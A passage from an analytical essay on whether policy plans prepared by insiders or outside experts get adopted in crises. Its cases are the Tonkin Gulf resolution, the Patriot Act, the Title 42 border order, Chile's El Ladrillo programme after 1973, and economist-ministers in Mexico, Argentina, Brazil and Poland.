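3. Do expert ministers cause adoption? On the insider view, an economist who becomes a minister persuades the president. On the leaders-choose view, the president hired the economist to carry out a decision already made. An appointment made for unrelated reasons would help to separate the two.

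4. Which insiders matter? Keynes's remark points to career officials, who may apply the theories of their youth for decades. Schneider's argument points to political appointees, whom investors can see. An organisation with money for only one programme would have to choose between training future civil servants and getting to know a candidate's staff.

5. Does the claim hold between countries? Some policies, such as cleaning up a shared sea, need several governments to agree. If experts in government make the difference, countries that employ them should move first and press the others. If circulation is enough, countries with equal access to the science should move at about the same time, whoever works in their ministries.

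6. Can outside bodies substitute for posts? On Hayek's view, a research institute should publish bold work and keep its distance from power. On the insider view, its reports will go unread in a crisis unless someone in the building trusts it. And if leaders choose first, the institute's most valuable product may be a list of people ready to serve a president who already agrees with it.

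## Plans already held by officials: Tonkin Gulf 1964, the Patriot Act and Title 42

In late May 1964, officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration drafted a resolution in which Congress would back the use of American armed force in Southeast Asia. Johnson did not send it to Congress. On 4 August he received reports that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Three days later Congress passed a similar resolution, by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate.

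Officials had drafted the Tonkin Gulf resolution before the crisis of August 1964 and were still in office when it began, and Congress adopted the resolution within days. This fits the claim that prepared ideas need people inside government. But the same officials had proposed the same idea to President Johnson in June without success, so the case can also help show what else has to change before a government uses a plan that its own officials have ready.

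### The resolution that Johnson did not send

The idea of asking Congress for a resolution came before the draft. South Vietnam's government was losing ground to the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas supported by North Vietnam, and some American officials wanted to put military pressure on the North. In February 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, sent Secretary of State Dean Rusk a list of points for Johnson to make to congressional leaders "in asking for a Resolution". The memorandum is in the State Department's official document collection, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume I, Vietnam, 1964*.

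The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, reproduce a timetable that officials had prepared by 23 May. Thirty days before the first air strike on North Vietnam, Johnson would launch the resolution in a speech. Ten days later Congress would pass it, authorising "whatever is necessary". Talks with allies and public warnings from South Vietnam's leader, General Nguyen Khanh, would follow, and then the bombing. Under this plan, the resolution was the first step in the campaign, not a response to attacks on American ships.

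The senior officials who reviewed the timetable dropped it within days, apparently because they feared a war they couldn't keep limited, but they kept the resolution among their recommendations. At a conference in Honolulu in early June, Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon, doubted that Johnson needed a resolution if the United States only meant to answer attacks in kind. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States might have to send as many as seven divisions. Rusk said public opinion was badly divided, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought the vote would be a powerful deterrent. A State Department official then read out the text of the resolution.

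McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, and his brother William, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the Far East, wrote the main papers of the next fortnight. *Presidential Decisions* (Wright and Kraemer, 1968), an internal government history of the crisis, summarises McGeorge's memorandum of 10 June, which listed the "disagreeable questions" that the administration would have to answer: whether the resolution was a blank cheque, what kinds of force it covered, whether Southeast Asia mattered that much, and what had changed to make the president need a resolution now. McGeorge thought winning the vote would take a major public campaign, which would stake more American prestige on success in the region.

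He also said that "in the absence of acute emergency", Congress could pass a resolution only "within the next three weeks". He added that there was a strong case against making so heavy a commitment yet. If the situation changed drastically, the president could call an emergency session, certainly in November and conceivably in September.

William Bundy argued for a congressional resolution in a paper of 12 June. He wrote that the administration did not expect to attack North Vietnam soon, but that events in Laos or South Vietnam might force it to reconsider, and a resolution would leave the president free to act during the election campaign. Three days later, McGeorge Bundy circulated another paper before a meeting with Rusk and McNamara. It outlined a policy of reconnaissance flights, South Vietnamese air strikes in Laos, small deployments and diplomacy without a resolution, on the assumption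 that these measures could protect American interests for six months.

The Pentagon historians treated that paper as the White House's answer. They found no record of what anyone said at the meeting, and according to the State Department's notes on the documents, Johnson had not attended the discussion on 10 June, so any account of his reasons is partly guesswork. The historians pointed to the approaching party conventions, to an election in which Vietnam was an issue, and to his belief that milder measures were still available. Most of the agencies involved had supported the resolution, and they had a draft, a legislative strategy and daily access to the president, but he didn't use the draft at that point.

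### The reprisal of 4 August

On 2 August three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer *Maddox*. Johnson sent a protest and a second destroyer but did not retaliate. McNamara later testified that officials had thought the attack might be a miscalculation or a local commander's impulse.

Two days later the navy reported a second attack. At lunch, at about one o'clock, Johnson decided on air strikes, and the first aircraft left their carrier at 10:43 that night. They hit four boat bases and an oil depot. *Military Pressures Against NVN*, a section of the Pentagon Papers, concludes that earlier planning made this immediate reaction possible. Johnson's advisers had recommended such strikes in the early summer, and although he had put the recommendations aside, the planning by then went "down to detailed targeting".

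That is the best direct evidence from Tonkin Gulf for the value of a staff-held plan, but it is limited. The historians don't estimate how much longer the strikes would have taken without the planning, and one carrier was already close by and a second was on its way. Johnson also used only a small part of what his advisers had prepared. They had designed a campaign to make North Vietnam give up the war in the South, but he ordered one round of strikes and presented it as a single reprisal. The planners also removed a fifth target because it was near China.

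The speed of the response also left little time to check whether the attack had happened. Soon after lunch the commander in the Pacific passed on a message from the *Maddox* that many of the reported torpedoes "appear doubtful" because of freak weather, over-eager sonar operators and a lack of visual sightings. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reviewed the evidence before five o'clock and concluded that the attack was real. The State Department's *Summary Notes of the 538th Meeting of the National Security Council* record that Carl Rowan, who ran the government's information agency, asked early that evening whether they knew for a fact that it had happened. McNamara answered, "We will know definitely in the morning," but the aircraft took off that night.

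There was almost certainly no attack on 4 August. Robert Hanyok, a National Security Agency historian, reached that conclusion in a study the agency declassified in 2005. He found that intelligence staff had passed on the intercepts that seemed to confirm an attack and left out most of those that didn't. If officials had not already had strike plans, preparing the strikes might have taken long enough for the doubts to reach Johnson with more force, though nobody can know whether he would have listened.

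### How much of the May text Congress passed

At the same evening meeting, Rusk read out a draft resolution. The State Department's editors could not tell who had written it. Comparing it with the 25 May draft and the version Congress passed on 7 August shows what became of the May draft.

| | Draft of 25 May | Draft of 4 August | Passed on 7 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grievance** | North Vietnam broke the Geneva agreements of 1954 and 1962 | Attacks on American ships, then the same breaches | Attacks on American ships, as part of a wider campaign |
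| **Attacks on American forces** | Not covered | President may "respond instantly" | "All necessary measures" to repel them and "to prevent further aggression" |
| **Countries protected** | South Vietnam and Laos | Any nation in Southeast Asia that asks | Any member or protocol state of the regional defence treaty that asks |
| **Threat to those countries** | Aggression or subversion from any communist country | Aggression or subversion | None specified; help is for "defense of its freedom" |
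| **Money** | Two years' spending, with the sums left blank | None | None |
| **Expiry** | None | None | When the president finds the area secure, or when Congress ends it |

(The treaty's protocol covered South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, so all three qualified in the final version.)

The draft of 4 August repeats, almost word for word, the May draft's charge that North Vietnam had subverted the South by supplying "direction, training, personnel and arms" for guerrilla war, and most of its passage on Laos. Whoever wrote it worked from the May draft or a later version of it. Most of the repeated passages disappeared over the next three days. The longest one left in the final text is a statement that the United States had no territorial, military or political ambitions in the region and wanted its peoples to "work out their own destinies in their own way".

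The core of the May draft also reused older language. It provided that "if the President determines the necessity thereof, the United States is prepared" to give military help to countries that ask for it. Congress had used those words in a 1957 resolution on the Middle East that President Eisenhower had requested. The final version's expiry clause, which is in neither earlier draft, also closely follows the 1957 resolution. Rusk told the meeting that his draft resembled the Middle East resolution, and Johnson told congressional leaders that evening, "We have taken the resolutions you have had in the past."

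Congress therefore adopted the idea from the staff-held plan but only fragments of its text. The May draft's longest section, on how to pay for the help, was dropped. The part that mattered most in August, on attacks against American forces, wasn't in the May draft. A competent lawyer could have written something similar in an afternoon by working from the 1957 resolution, so the May drafting probably saved hours or days.

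The arguments officials had rehearsed in June may have helped more. McGeorge Bundy had feared being asked what had changed, and now the administration had an answer that nobody in Congress wanted to dispute. It no longer needed the campaign of speeches and official reports that he had thought necessary. Johnson told the congressional leaders that he didn't think he needed a resolution but that it was "a lot better to have it", given what had happened in Korea, where President Truman had gone to war without one. He also said that asking for one and not getting it would be very damaging. That risk, which he would have run in June, had almost disappeared by 4 August.

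Johnson also changed what the resolution was for. His advisers had wanted it to build support for a rising campaign against the North. According to the Pentagon Papers, he used it in the middle of an election campaign to strengthen support for his Vietnam policy as a whole. (It later served the advisers' purpose too, when his administration cited it as authority for the much larger war that began in 1965.)

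### Bien Hoa and the Brinks Hotel

Johnson did not retaliate again in the autumn of 1964, although he had plans ready, which suggests that having a plan was not enough. In September he had approved a set of modest measures that, according to the Pentagon Papers' summary, included being ready to answer further North Vietnamese attacks "on a tit-for-tat basis". The Joint Chiefs had just proposed, for the second time in two weeks, a bombing campaign against a list of 94 targets.

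On 1 November Viet Cong mortars hit the American air base at Bien Hoa, near Saigon, killing at least four Americans and wrecking several bombers. The Joint Chiefs and Maxwell Taylor, who had succeeded Lodge as ambassador, urged a reprisal. Johnson refused and set up a working group under William Bundy to review the whole policy. In early December he approved a paper that again provided for reprisals after major attacks. On Christmas Eve a Viet Cong bomb exploded at the Brinks Hotel in Saigon, where American officers lived, killing two Americans and injuring dozens of people. Taylor and the military commanders asked for a reprisal, and Johnson refused again.

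In August, North Vietnam's own navy had fired on the *Maddox* in international waters, whereas guerrillas inside South Vietnam carried out the two later attacks, and Hanoi's part in them was harder to prove. The State Department held that reprisals for Viet Cong attacks were right in principle but need not follow every one. This can't fully explain the different responses, however, because Johnson ordered air strikes on the North within hours when guerrillas attacked an American base at Pleiku on 7 February 1965, killing eight Americans.

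Domestic politics probably mattered more in November. The attack on Bien Hoa came two days before the presidential election, in which Johnson was presenting himself as more restrained than Barry Goldwater. In August the election had given him a reason to act, since a single limited strike answered the charge that he was weak. He had telephoned Goldwater and won his approval before announcing it. By Christmas the election was over, but South Vietnam's generals had just dissolved the country's civilian legislature. In a cable to Taylor, Johnson complained of the political confusion in Saigon, poor security at American buildings and the presence of American families, whom the other side might attack in return.

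The strike plans changed little between the Brinks bombing and the attack on Pleiku, but the advice Johnson received did change. In late January, McGeorge Bundy and McNamara wrote to him that his existing policy could lead only to defeat and that they favoured greater use of force. Bundy was in Vietnam when the guerrillas struck Pleiku, and he telephoned to recommend a reprisal. Insiders may well have influenced the February decision, but if so, they did it by persuading the president about the war as a whole rather than by keeping a list of targets.

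In six months, Johnson received reports of five attacks on American forces. Each time, his officials had strikes prepared or could soon have prepared them. He ordered strikes after two of the reported attacks, one of which had not happened. The Pentagon historians believed that the August raids made the next decision to bomb much easier. That may be true, but Johnson twice refused to order strikes before he made that decision.

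### The Patriot Act

The American response to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 followed a similar pattern, except that Congress had been the one to refuse the plans beforehand. The Justice Department sent Congress a bill eight days after the attacks, and President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October. The law runs to more than 130 printed pages, too much for anyone to have written from scratch in that time, and much of it predated the attacks.

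Viet Dinh, a law professor who had joined the department that spring as assistant attorney general for legal policy, led the drafting, according to Robert O'Harrow's reconstruction in the *Washington Post* a year later. Dinh was a political appointee, but the department had already asked for several of the bill's surveillance powers when Clinton was president.

One request concerned roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone instead of covering a single line. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked Congress to make them easier to use in criminal investigations. Congress left this out of its 1996 antiterrorism law but granted a version of it in 1998. The Patriot Act extended roving wiretaps to intelligence investigations. Another request concerned pen registers, which record the numbers a phone dials but not what anyone says. In 2000 the administration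 proposed applying the rules for pen registers to the internet and making one court's order valid nationwide. The proposal failed, but section 216 of the Patriot Act made both changes. Joe Biden told *The New Republic* that the bill from Bush's attorney general, John Ashcroft, was really his own, an understandable exaggeration given that he had introduced Clinton's counterterrorism bill in the Senate in early 1995.

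Officials outside the Justice Department already had plans for other parts of the Patriot Act. The Treasury under Clinton had sought new powers against foreign banks that laundered money, and a House committee approved a bill in 2000, but it went no further. Senator Carl Levin, whose staff had investigated the same banks, introduced his own bill in August 2001. The act's money-laundering title drew on this work.

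A government can use a plan held by its staff even after the people who wrote it have left office. Clinton's appointees had left by September 2001, but a Republican administration took up their proposals because the drafts and many of the career lawyers who understood them were still there. Ashcroft championed the proposals even though, as a senator in 1997, he had campaigned against the Clinton administration's attempts to secure government access to encrypted messages.

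The parts that were new in 2001 met more resistance. The department asked for power to indefinitely detain non-citizens it suspected of terrorism, but Congress required it to charge them or begin deportation proceedings within seven days. Congress also made many of the surveillance powers expire at the end of 2005. Better preparation by officials may not be why the older proposals passed more easily. Indefinite detention is a much larger power than a nationwide pen-register order, and would probably have alarmed Congress however long the department had worked on it.

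### The Title 42 border order

In the third case, the president was willing from the start. A 1944 law, in Title 42 of the United States Code, lets federal health authorities bar entry to people who might bring in a dangerous disease. On 20 March 2020, Robert Redfield, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used it in response to Covid-19. His order allowed border agents to expel people who arrived from Mexico or Canada without valid documents, and denied those people the chance to apply for asylum.

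Stephen Miller, President Trump's chief adviser on immigration, had wanted to use the law for years. Caitlin Dickerson and Michael Shear reported in *The New York Times* in May 2020 that he had looked for evidence of disease among migrant groups travelling towards the border in 2018. In 2019 he proposed using health powers when mumps spread through immigration detention centres in six states, and again when influenza reached Border Patrol stations. Trump liked the idea. On some of these occasions, cabinet secretaries and government lawyers talked them out of it, arguing that the outbreaks were not serious enough to justify such an order legally.

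Covid-19 removed that objection, but specialists at the CDC still had doubts. The Associated Press reported in October 2020 that Martin Cetron, who ran the agency's quarantine division, refused to support the order because he saw no valid public health reason for it. Lawyers elsewhere in the government took over the work. According to the same report, Vice President Mike Pence then called Redfield and told him to issue the order, though Pence's office denied this. Anne Schuchat, the CDC's second most senior official at the time, later told congressional investigators that most of the evidence then available did not support the policy.

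As far as the published reporting shows, Miller had a statute and an argument ready but no finished order. By a strict standard that is less than a prepared idea, but it was enough here because the law already gave the government the power, and an order of a few pages could put it into effect. The measure then proved hard to remove. The Biden administration kept it at first, tried to end it in 2022 but was blocked by a court injunction, and let it lapse in May 2023. By then border agents had used it more than 2.8 million times.

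Both sides of this dispute included insiders. Cetron held the post with the relevant expertise, and Miller held one close to the president. A tally that records only whether an idea had a supporter inside government would count this case as a success for insiders and leave out the opposition from Cetron and Schuchat, who were also insiders.

### What the plans contributed

Each of these ideas had been rejected before the crisis, by Johnson in June 1964, by Congress in the 1990s and 2000, and by lawyers and cabinet members in 2018 and 2019. There is little sign that improvements to the plans won these people over. An event changed the political or legal situation, and officials had a plan ready when it did. This fits the argument that leaders choose first, if "leaders" includes everyone with the power to block a plan.

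That argument is weaker on the details. Bush plainly wanted stronger powers against terrorism, but he is unlikely to have had a view on pen registers. Somebody had to decide within eight days what "stronger powers" meant, and much of the answer came from the department's old requests. Johnson, by contrast, chose the scale of his reprisal himself and went through the text of his resolution with congressional leaders. Plans held by staff probably have the most influence on clauses that politicians are too busy to read.

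The evidence is mixed on whether public circulation helps ideas get adopted. The Tonkin draft was top secret, and this did not hinder its adoption. But it was modeled on a public law that senators remembered and cited in debate. Richard Nixon had also publicly called for strikes on North Vietnam in April 1964, though he lacked the list of targets that officials had.

These three cases are famous because a government acted, so they don't show how often such plans are used. The Pentagon Papers give a rough idea for 1964. Besides the resolution and the strikes, officials proposed offering North Vietnam food aid if it stopped supporting the Viet Cong, and bombing it without publicly admitting it if it refused. They also proposed placing Americans in the South Vietnamese chain of command down to district level, and provoking North Vietnam into attacks that would justify a bombing campaign. The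 proposals came from an ambassador, senior civilians and the Joint Chiefs. Johnson ordered none of them that year in the form proposed, although a sustained bombing campaign began in March 1965.

Most of the plans that governments used were originally meant for other problems. Officials wrote the Tonkin Gulf resolution to prepare for a bombing campaign, the Clinton administration wanted its internet rules largely to fight computer crime, and Miller wanted to reduce immigration. A measure that officials prepared before an emergency may therefore suit their earlier purpose better than the emergency, and a legislator with two days to vote on it has little time to notice.

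## Chile 1973: a programme written outside government

On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, a Marxist elected three years earlier. Prices rose by 606 per cent that year, and the officers who took power had no economic programme of their own. Within weeks, however, senior officials were reading a thick typescript, known in Chile as *El Ladrillo* ("the brick"), which proposed to free prices, open the country to imports and end much of the state's role in business.

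Officials already in government drafted the Tonkin Gulf resolution, but El Ladrillo was written mostly by university economists for a government that did not yet exist. Chile is therefore an obvious case against the claim that the people who prepare a plan must be in government before the crisis. The strength of that case depends on how the plan reached the military officers and why they took nineteen months to adopt it in full. Most of the evidence on both points comes from the people who wrote the plan.

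### How the economists wrote it

Sergio de Castro, the group's leading figure, gives the fullest account in his prologue to *El Ladrillo*, which the Centro de Estudios Públicos first published in 1992. He begins with a 1956 agreement between the Catholic University in Santiago and the University of Chicago. Chicago would train Chilean postgraduates until the Catholic University had at least four full-time economics teachers, and the American government's aid agency supported the scheme. Nearly a hundred Chileans eventually studied at Chicago, though only six had completed doctorates in economics there by 1973, according to Leonidas Montes's *Friedman's two visits to Chile in context*. People later called the whole group the "Chicago Boys", although several members had studied elsewhere.

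For years they had little influence. Some took posts in the central bank and the finance ministry under President Eduardo Frei (1964–1970), but this did not get their ideas adopted. Pablo Baraona, who also helped write the programme, recalls in *La política económica del gobierno militar* that economists who favoured state-led industry heavily outnumbered them there.

The Catholic University's economists wrote their first programme for Jorge Alessandri, the conservative candidate in the 1970 election. In 1967 and 1968 they taught a course for leading businessmen, who then invited them to help prepare his platform. The Edwards group, which owned the newspaper *El Mercurio*, financed the research centre where they worked. Their draft already contained most of the later plan: lower trade barriers, free prices, a simpler tax system, a capital market and new pensions.

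De Castro presented the programme to Alessandri's main advisers between April and June 1970. The businessmen running the campaign said they agreed with it but wanted to go much more slowly. The economists thought a government that went slowly would fail and give up. Alessandri told both sides that their differences were mainly a matter of words, and de Castro admits he can't say how much of the programme the candidate accepted. In *Modernización, desarrollo, dictadura*, a review of a book of interviews with de Castro, the historian Joaquín Fermandois (2007) describes an angrier meeting. The politicians around Alessandri doubted that a country with powerful unions and frequent strikes would put up with such a sudden change. Allende won the election, and the economists went back to teaching.

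The group resumed work after a national strike in October 1972, when one member, Emilio Sanfuentes, persuaded the others that Allende's government could not last. From March 1973 about a dozen people met in the evenings, usually once a week and later more often. They argued for a long time about who should own the land, the banks, the mines and the companies that Allende had taken over. Álvaro Bardón, who took part, later said they never settled what to do with the companies. The text left room for firms owned by their workers.

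By 11 September, El Ladrillo had finished chapters on trade, prices, money, taxes, pensions, farming and much else, but the first drafts of those on public works, housing and mining were still being typed. According to an introduction added that month, the authors deliberately did not take political constraints into account, the same constraints that had worried Alessandri's advisers three years earlier. It also contains a warning that a government which applied only part of the plan could cause serious distortions.

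### Who gave it to the navy

De Castro writes that only one of the authors had contact with the navy's high command, and that the others neither knew nor suspected this. He says they were very surprised to find that the junta, the four commanders who now ruled Chile, had their document and was thinking of using it. He doesn't name the contact.

Baraona says that Sanfuentes and Roberto Kelly, a retired naval officer, delivered the plan to the navy in September 1973. Kelly was not an author, and by his own account his part was to carry pages and read them. Sanfuentes is therefore the most likely candidate for de Castro's unnamed author. The Universidad Finis Terrae's *Un balance sobre la Prensa, la Economía y las Artes* (1999) includes a conversation between Kelly and six of the economists. An editors' note to it describes Hernán Cubillos, a former naval officer then working at *El Mercurio*,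 as the link between the navy and the economists. Fermandois also thinks that the plan may have reached the admirals through Cubillos. These accounts are compatible, since the plan could have passed through several people.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on what the other authors knew. According to Baraona, early in 1973 someone went to see Admiral José Toribio Merino, who would lead the navy in the coup, and urged him to act. Merino replied that the navy had to know what to do next if it acted, and that he had no idea what he would do in government. The economists worked faster when they heard this, and faster still after a direct request from the navy. Kelly said in the recorded conversation that El Ladrillo was meant to show the armed forces that there was a way out. De Castro was in the room, and the published text records no objection from him. The conversation took place on 5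 May 1992, the same month de Castro signed the prologue.

De Castro may have known less than Baraona in 1973. But he also had good reason to prefer the version in which professors wrote a paper for the country's benefit and an unknown colleague passed it on, because the alternative is that they were drafting economic policy for a coup. Baraona's version is probably more reliable because it is more damaging to him, though he too insists that the economists and the officers had no prior agreement.

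Other evidence suggests that the ties involved more than one person. Bardón recalled that Nicanor Díaz, a general who later served the junta, had asked him for economics seminars before the coup. According to the summary in Guajardo Soto's *Neoliberalism as a capitalist revolution in Chile* (2019), the political scientist Juan Gabriel Valdés argued in *Pinochet's Economists* (1995) that the armed forces had neither a clear project nor advisers of their own, except for the navy, which was close to the free-market economists. Valdés was an opponent of the dictatorship and later a foreign minister, so he was not a neutral observer either. Baraona complained that an earlier version of Valdés's book selected facts to fit a thesis, but conceded that it was rich in documents. Luis Ortega Martínez's *Las operaciones ideológicas y políticas en la construcción de un nuevo proyecto* describes a new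 economic project taking shape among businessmen, academics and naval circles from the mid-1950s.

### Nineteen months of argument

The contact with the navy quickly led to jobs. De Castro remembers that Merino sent for him and told him he was now adviser to the general in charge of the economy ministry. Kelly took over ODEPLAN, the national planning office. According to a note in the Centro de Estudios Públicos edition, ODEPLAN added the programme's introduction in the third week of September and distributed about 200 numbered copies. Nearly all the authors soon left their universities for government posts.

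The junta had not yet committed to their plan. It asked Raúl Sáez, an experienced official who had been Frei's finance minister for a month, to hear the competing proposals. Baraona says the debate lasted about fifteen days and the copies went out afterwards. The dates fit poorly, since fifteen days after the coup was already the fourth week of September. Kelly's office may well have been circulating the plan while Sáez was still considering others.

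Sáez had at least two alternatives to El Ladrillo. One came from a lawyer in the comptroller's office, and its critics called it the plan of "the runaway horses". Another came from army officers who wanted the state to keep running much of the economy. De Castro believes that Sáez liked the lawyer's plan best but saw that it had only a couple of people behind it, whereas El Ladrillo came with enough economists to carry it out. This is a guess about Sáez's reasons, but it is more credible because it doesn't flatter de Castro.

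The economists' first posts were mostly junior, and for a year and a half they won some arguments and lost others. In October 1973 the finance minister, Admiral Lorenzo Gotuzzo, announced that Chile would open its economy to trade, but an advisory committee of mainly army officers kept resisting. The economists recalled that the committee repeatedly withdrew decrees the junta had already signed, before the comptroller could register them. Kelly's staff once spent months persuading everyone to repeal a rule that stopped employers from dismissing workers, but the economy minister withdrew the repeal just before the signing.

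Some of the opposition came from economists with the same training. Around the start of 1975, Carlos Massad, who had studied at Chicago alongside de Castro, proposed fixing prices to stop inflation. Sáez supported him, and so did Juan Villarzú and José Luis Zabala, two of the people who had written El Ladrillo, so the plan's writers inside government were on both sides of the dispute. De Castro's side won the argument, and Massad dropped out of the discussions.

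Historians disagree about when the junta adopted the programme. The Banco Central de Chile's institutional history divides these years into an emergency, a period of gradual reform and a fiscal shock. In *De la contrarrevolución a la revolución capitalista, 1973-1976*, Patricio Quiroga criticises writers who date Chile's "capitalist revolution" from the coup, and places its start at the end of 1976. Fermandois chooses 24 April 1975, when the finance minister, Jorge Cauas, announced the programme that Chileans call the shock plan. In the speech, reprinted in *Conversatorio a 50 años Jorge Cauas y la recuperación económica de Chile* (Cauas, Cáceres and Corbo, 2025), Cauas said that the president and the junta had asked him to design and carry out a programme to eradicate inflation. De Castro became economy minister the same month.

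### What turned the decision

By early 1975 the gradual approach was in trouble. Prices had risen by another 369 per cent in 1974. The price of copper, Chile's main export, had collapsed, and imported oil had become far more expensive. Fermandois thinks the shortage of foreign currency threatened the regime's survival and that Sáez had no coherent plan for dealing with it.

Milton Friedman visited Chile for six days at the end of March 1975, less than a month before Cauas's speech. He met General Augusto Pinochet, by then the dominant member of the junta, for forty-five minutes and advised him to slow the growth of the money supply sharply. Montes judges that writers have exaggerated Friedman's influence, often by treating this meeting as the turning point. Friedman probably had less effect than the former students already working in government. De Castro had been arguing against gradual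 reform since 1970, and he and his colleagues had been inside the ministries for eighteen months.

The economists give most of the credit to Pinochet. In the 1992 conversation, de Castro could name only one other general who would have supported them, and Sergio de la Cuadra said that any other officer in charge would have rejected the programme. Their account should be treated with some caution, because Pinochet was still commander of the army when they gave it, and a technocrat who says that the general decided everything also reduces his own responsibility. The prologue ends by describing the authors as Pinochet's collaborators.

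Fermandois reaches a similar conclusion for less flattering reasons. Pinochet understood little economics, but he wanted to strengthen his position within the junta and attach his name to a great national project. The economists offered him a complete plan and a disciplined team with no obvious political ambitions. The economists close to the Christian Democrats, by contrast, wanted an early return to elections, which would probably have brought Frei to power, so Pinochet's choice of programme also affected how long he would rule.

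Pinochet's choice is good evidence that leaders decide, but weaker evidence that they settle on a programme before hiring people who believe in it. He had no programme in September 1973, and others introduced him to the economists. The Cato Institute's *Una casa de libertades* credits Kelly with making the introduction early in the regime.

### How much of the plan the regime carried out

Baraona claims that the government carried out practically everything in El Ladrillo. This is roughly right for trade, prices and taxes. The regime also sold most of the banks and factories that Allende's government had taken over. It returned some of the land that earlier governments had expropriated and gave peasants individual titles to some of the rest. Private pension funds, which El Ladrillo discusses in a long chapter on social security, did not begin until 1981.

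Even friendly officers refused some measures. Merino, the economists' first protector in the junta, would not let them privatise the ports, and Baraona teased him that he stopped being a liberal when he reached the beach. Pinochet kept the copper mines that Allende had nationalised. When Ernesto Silva, one of the authors, spoke in favour of selling the state copper company, Pinochet ordered de Castro to remove him from the team. (Since the authors never finished their mining chapter, this was not strictly a departure from the text.)

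The government's largest omission from the programme was its commitment to democracy. The first aim in the programme's list, which Baraona quotes, was rapid and stable growth "within a truly democratic regime" that protected the rights of majorities and minorities. The government carried out the rest of the programme but abolished elections for fifteen years.

Economic results took a long time to improve. Output fell by almost 14 per cent in 1975, and unemployment rose to about a quarter of the workforce. Output fell by a similar amount in 1982, before a long recovery. Fermandois accepts that Chile needed a painful adjustment but thinks the economists applied their theory too directly and a more practical policy might have caused less hardship.

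### Repression as a condition

The regime could impose these losses because it had made opposition dangerous. It kept Chile under a state of siege for five years and a curfew for fourteen. Official commissions later found that its agents had killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people, and had imprisoned and tortured tens of thousands. Unions could not call the kind of strike that Alessandri's advisers had feared, and there was no congress to vote against the budget.

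In 1955 Chile's president, Carlos Ibáñez, hired an American consultancy, Klein-Saks, to deal with inflation. Its advisers recommended freer trade and prices, the sale of state companies, a balanced budget and a reform of social security, much of what de Castro's group would later propose. The government applied mainly the monetary measures, and inflation fell from 77.5 to 17.2 per cent by 1957. But the programme provoked strong protests, and the government did not renew the contract. The 1950s differed from the 1970s in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that access to the government was not enough for a programme this painful as long as people could resist it.

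Repression also reduced the number of ideas competing with El Ladrillo. Baraona says that the junta had nobody else to turn to, because only the economists who wrote it could have run a reasonable economic policy. Allende's failure had discredited many of their rivals, but Guajardo Soto recounts that the regime also took over the universities, dismissed professors who disagreed with it and censored research critical of its reforms. It purged the economics institute at the University of Chile and closed a neighbouring centre for social research.

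The economists did not control the repression, and the secret police even opposed their programme because of the social harm it caused. The economists still depended on the repression, because their plan ignored political constraints and a dictatorship could ignore them too. Fermandois thinks a working democracy in Latin America could hardly have carried out the plan before the 1990s.

### What the case means for the insider claim

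Chile counts against the strict claim that prepared ideas need people already inside government to be adopted in a crisis. When Allende's government fell, the programme's authors were teaching or working in business. Some had held technical posts in earlier governments, but none was in the high command that was about to rule Chile. They were given government posts after the coup because of the plan and the contacts who had passed it on.

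The junta gave the economists posts in 1973 partly because they had a plan ready, and it announced the opening to trade that October, so the authors' absence from government had not prevented the first stage of adoption. A defender of the strict form could argue that the crisis that mattered was the collapse of copper revenue and the persistent inflation of 1974 and 1975, when the authors were already in government. This defence has some merit, though it leaves out how they got there. The shock plan was a separate decision from the choice of El Ladrillo in 1973, and Cauas, who designed the shock plan, was not among the authors whom de Castro lists. Eighteen months in the ministries had also given the economists time to win Pinochet's confidence and defeat the price-fixers.

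The contact form fits better. Merino counts as a contact in post when the crisis broke, because he was a serving admiral, his colleagues received the plan, and as a member of the junta he placed de Castro in the economy ministry within days. Kelly and Cubillos do not count, because both had left the navy. Merino was an unusual contact, though, since he belonged to the armed forces that were about to seize the government rather than to the government itself. Friends in Allende's ministries would not have helped get the plan adopted.

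It is less certain that they needed him. De Castro's colleagues had been writing on economics in *El Mercurio* since the late 1960s, so Sáez could have found them without the navy's help, and he also heard a proposal from a lawyer with no comparable team. But newspaper readers knew only the general doctrine. The plan was not published until 1992, and the officers who used it in 1973 had been given a copy. The navy probably got it to them sooner and got its authors their first government jobs, but the 1975 decision depended much more on Pinochet.

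The authors were also unusually easy to hire. Kelly remembered that the officers trusted them because they accepted modest posts for very little money, and he thought the officers would have turned away anyone who insisted on being finance minister. If de Castro is right about Sáez, the junta chose El Ladrillo because its authors were willing to come and do the work, even though Sáez preferred another plan.

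## Economists in finance ministries: Mexico, Argentina, Brazil and Poland

Between 1987 and 1994 the governments of Mexico, Argentina, Brazil and Poland each adopted a plan that brought very high inflation down. Economists designed all four plans, and the minister most closely associated with each was a former academic. None of these countries was a military dictatorship like the one that employed Chile's economists, so more people could object.

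Political scientists call ministers of this kind technopols. *Technopols* (Domínguez 1997) uses the word for technically trained people who reach the top of political life and try to change their country's politics as well as its economy. John Williamson had earlier used it more loosely, for economists who accept political office. *The Politics of Technopols* (Joignant 2011) is stricter. It reserves the word for experts who held power in a political party before joining the government, and calls the others technocrats. By that definition, Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a Brazilian sociologist and senator, is clearly a technopol, while the Polish economist Leszek Balcerowicz, whom a new prime minister hired from a university, is a technocrat.

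The distinction between elected politicians and appointed experts may matter for unpopular policies. *Technocratic Government and Economic Policy* (Alexiadou 2018) uses a simple model in which a minister's results are the sum of ability and effort. An elected politician with a doctorate in economics has the ability, but may put less effort into a reform that could end their career. An appointed expert risks less, but may have less experience of getting policies through a cabinet.

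Both main books on technopols study people who had reached power. For *The Political Economy of Policy Reform* (1994), Williamson commissioned thirteen country studies from technopols who had played leading parts in reforms, including Balcerowicz. Domínguez and his contributors studied five Latin American leaders, among them Cardoso, Pedro Aspe of Mexico and Domingo Cavallo of Argentina, and interviewed each of them. The World Bank's *What triggers reforms?* reproduces Williamson's list of sixteen conditions that might help reform, some of which he rejected. The list includes a crisis, a united economic team and economists in political office. Williamson's sample was almost certain to meet the last condition, because it consisted of reforms that an economist in office was available to describe.

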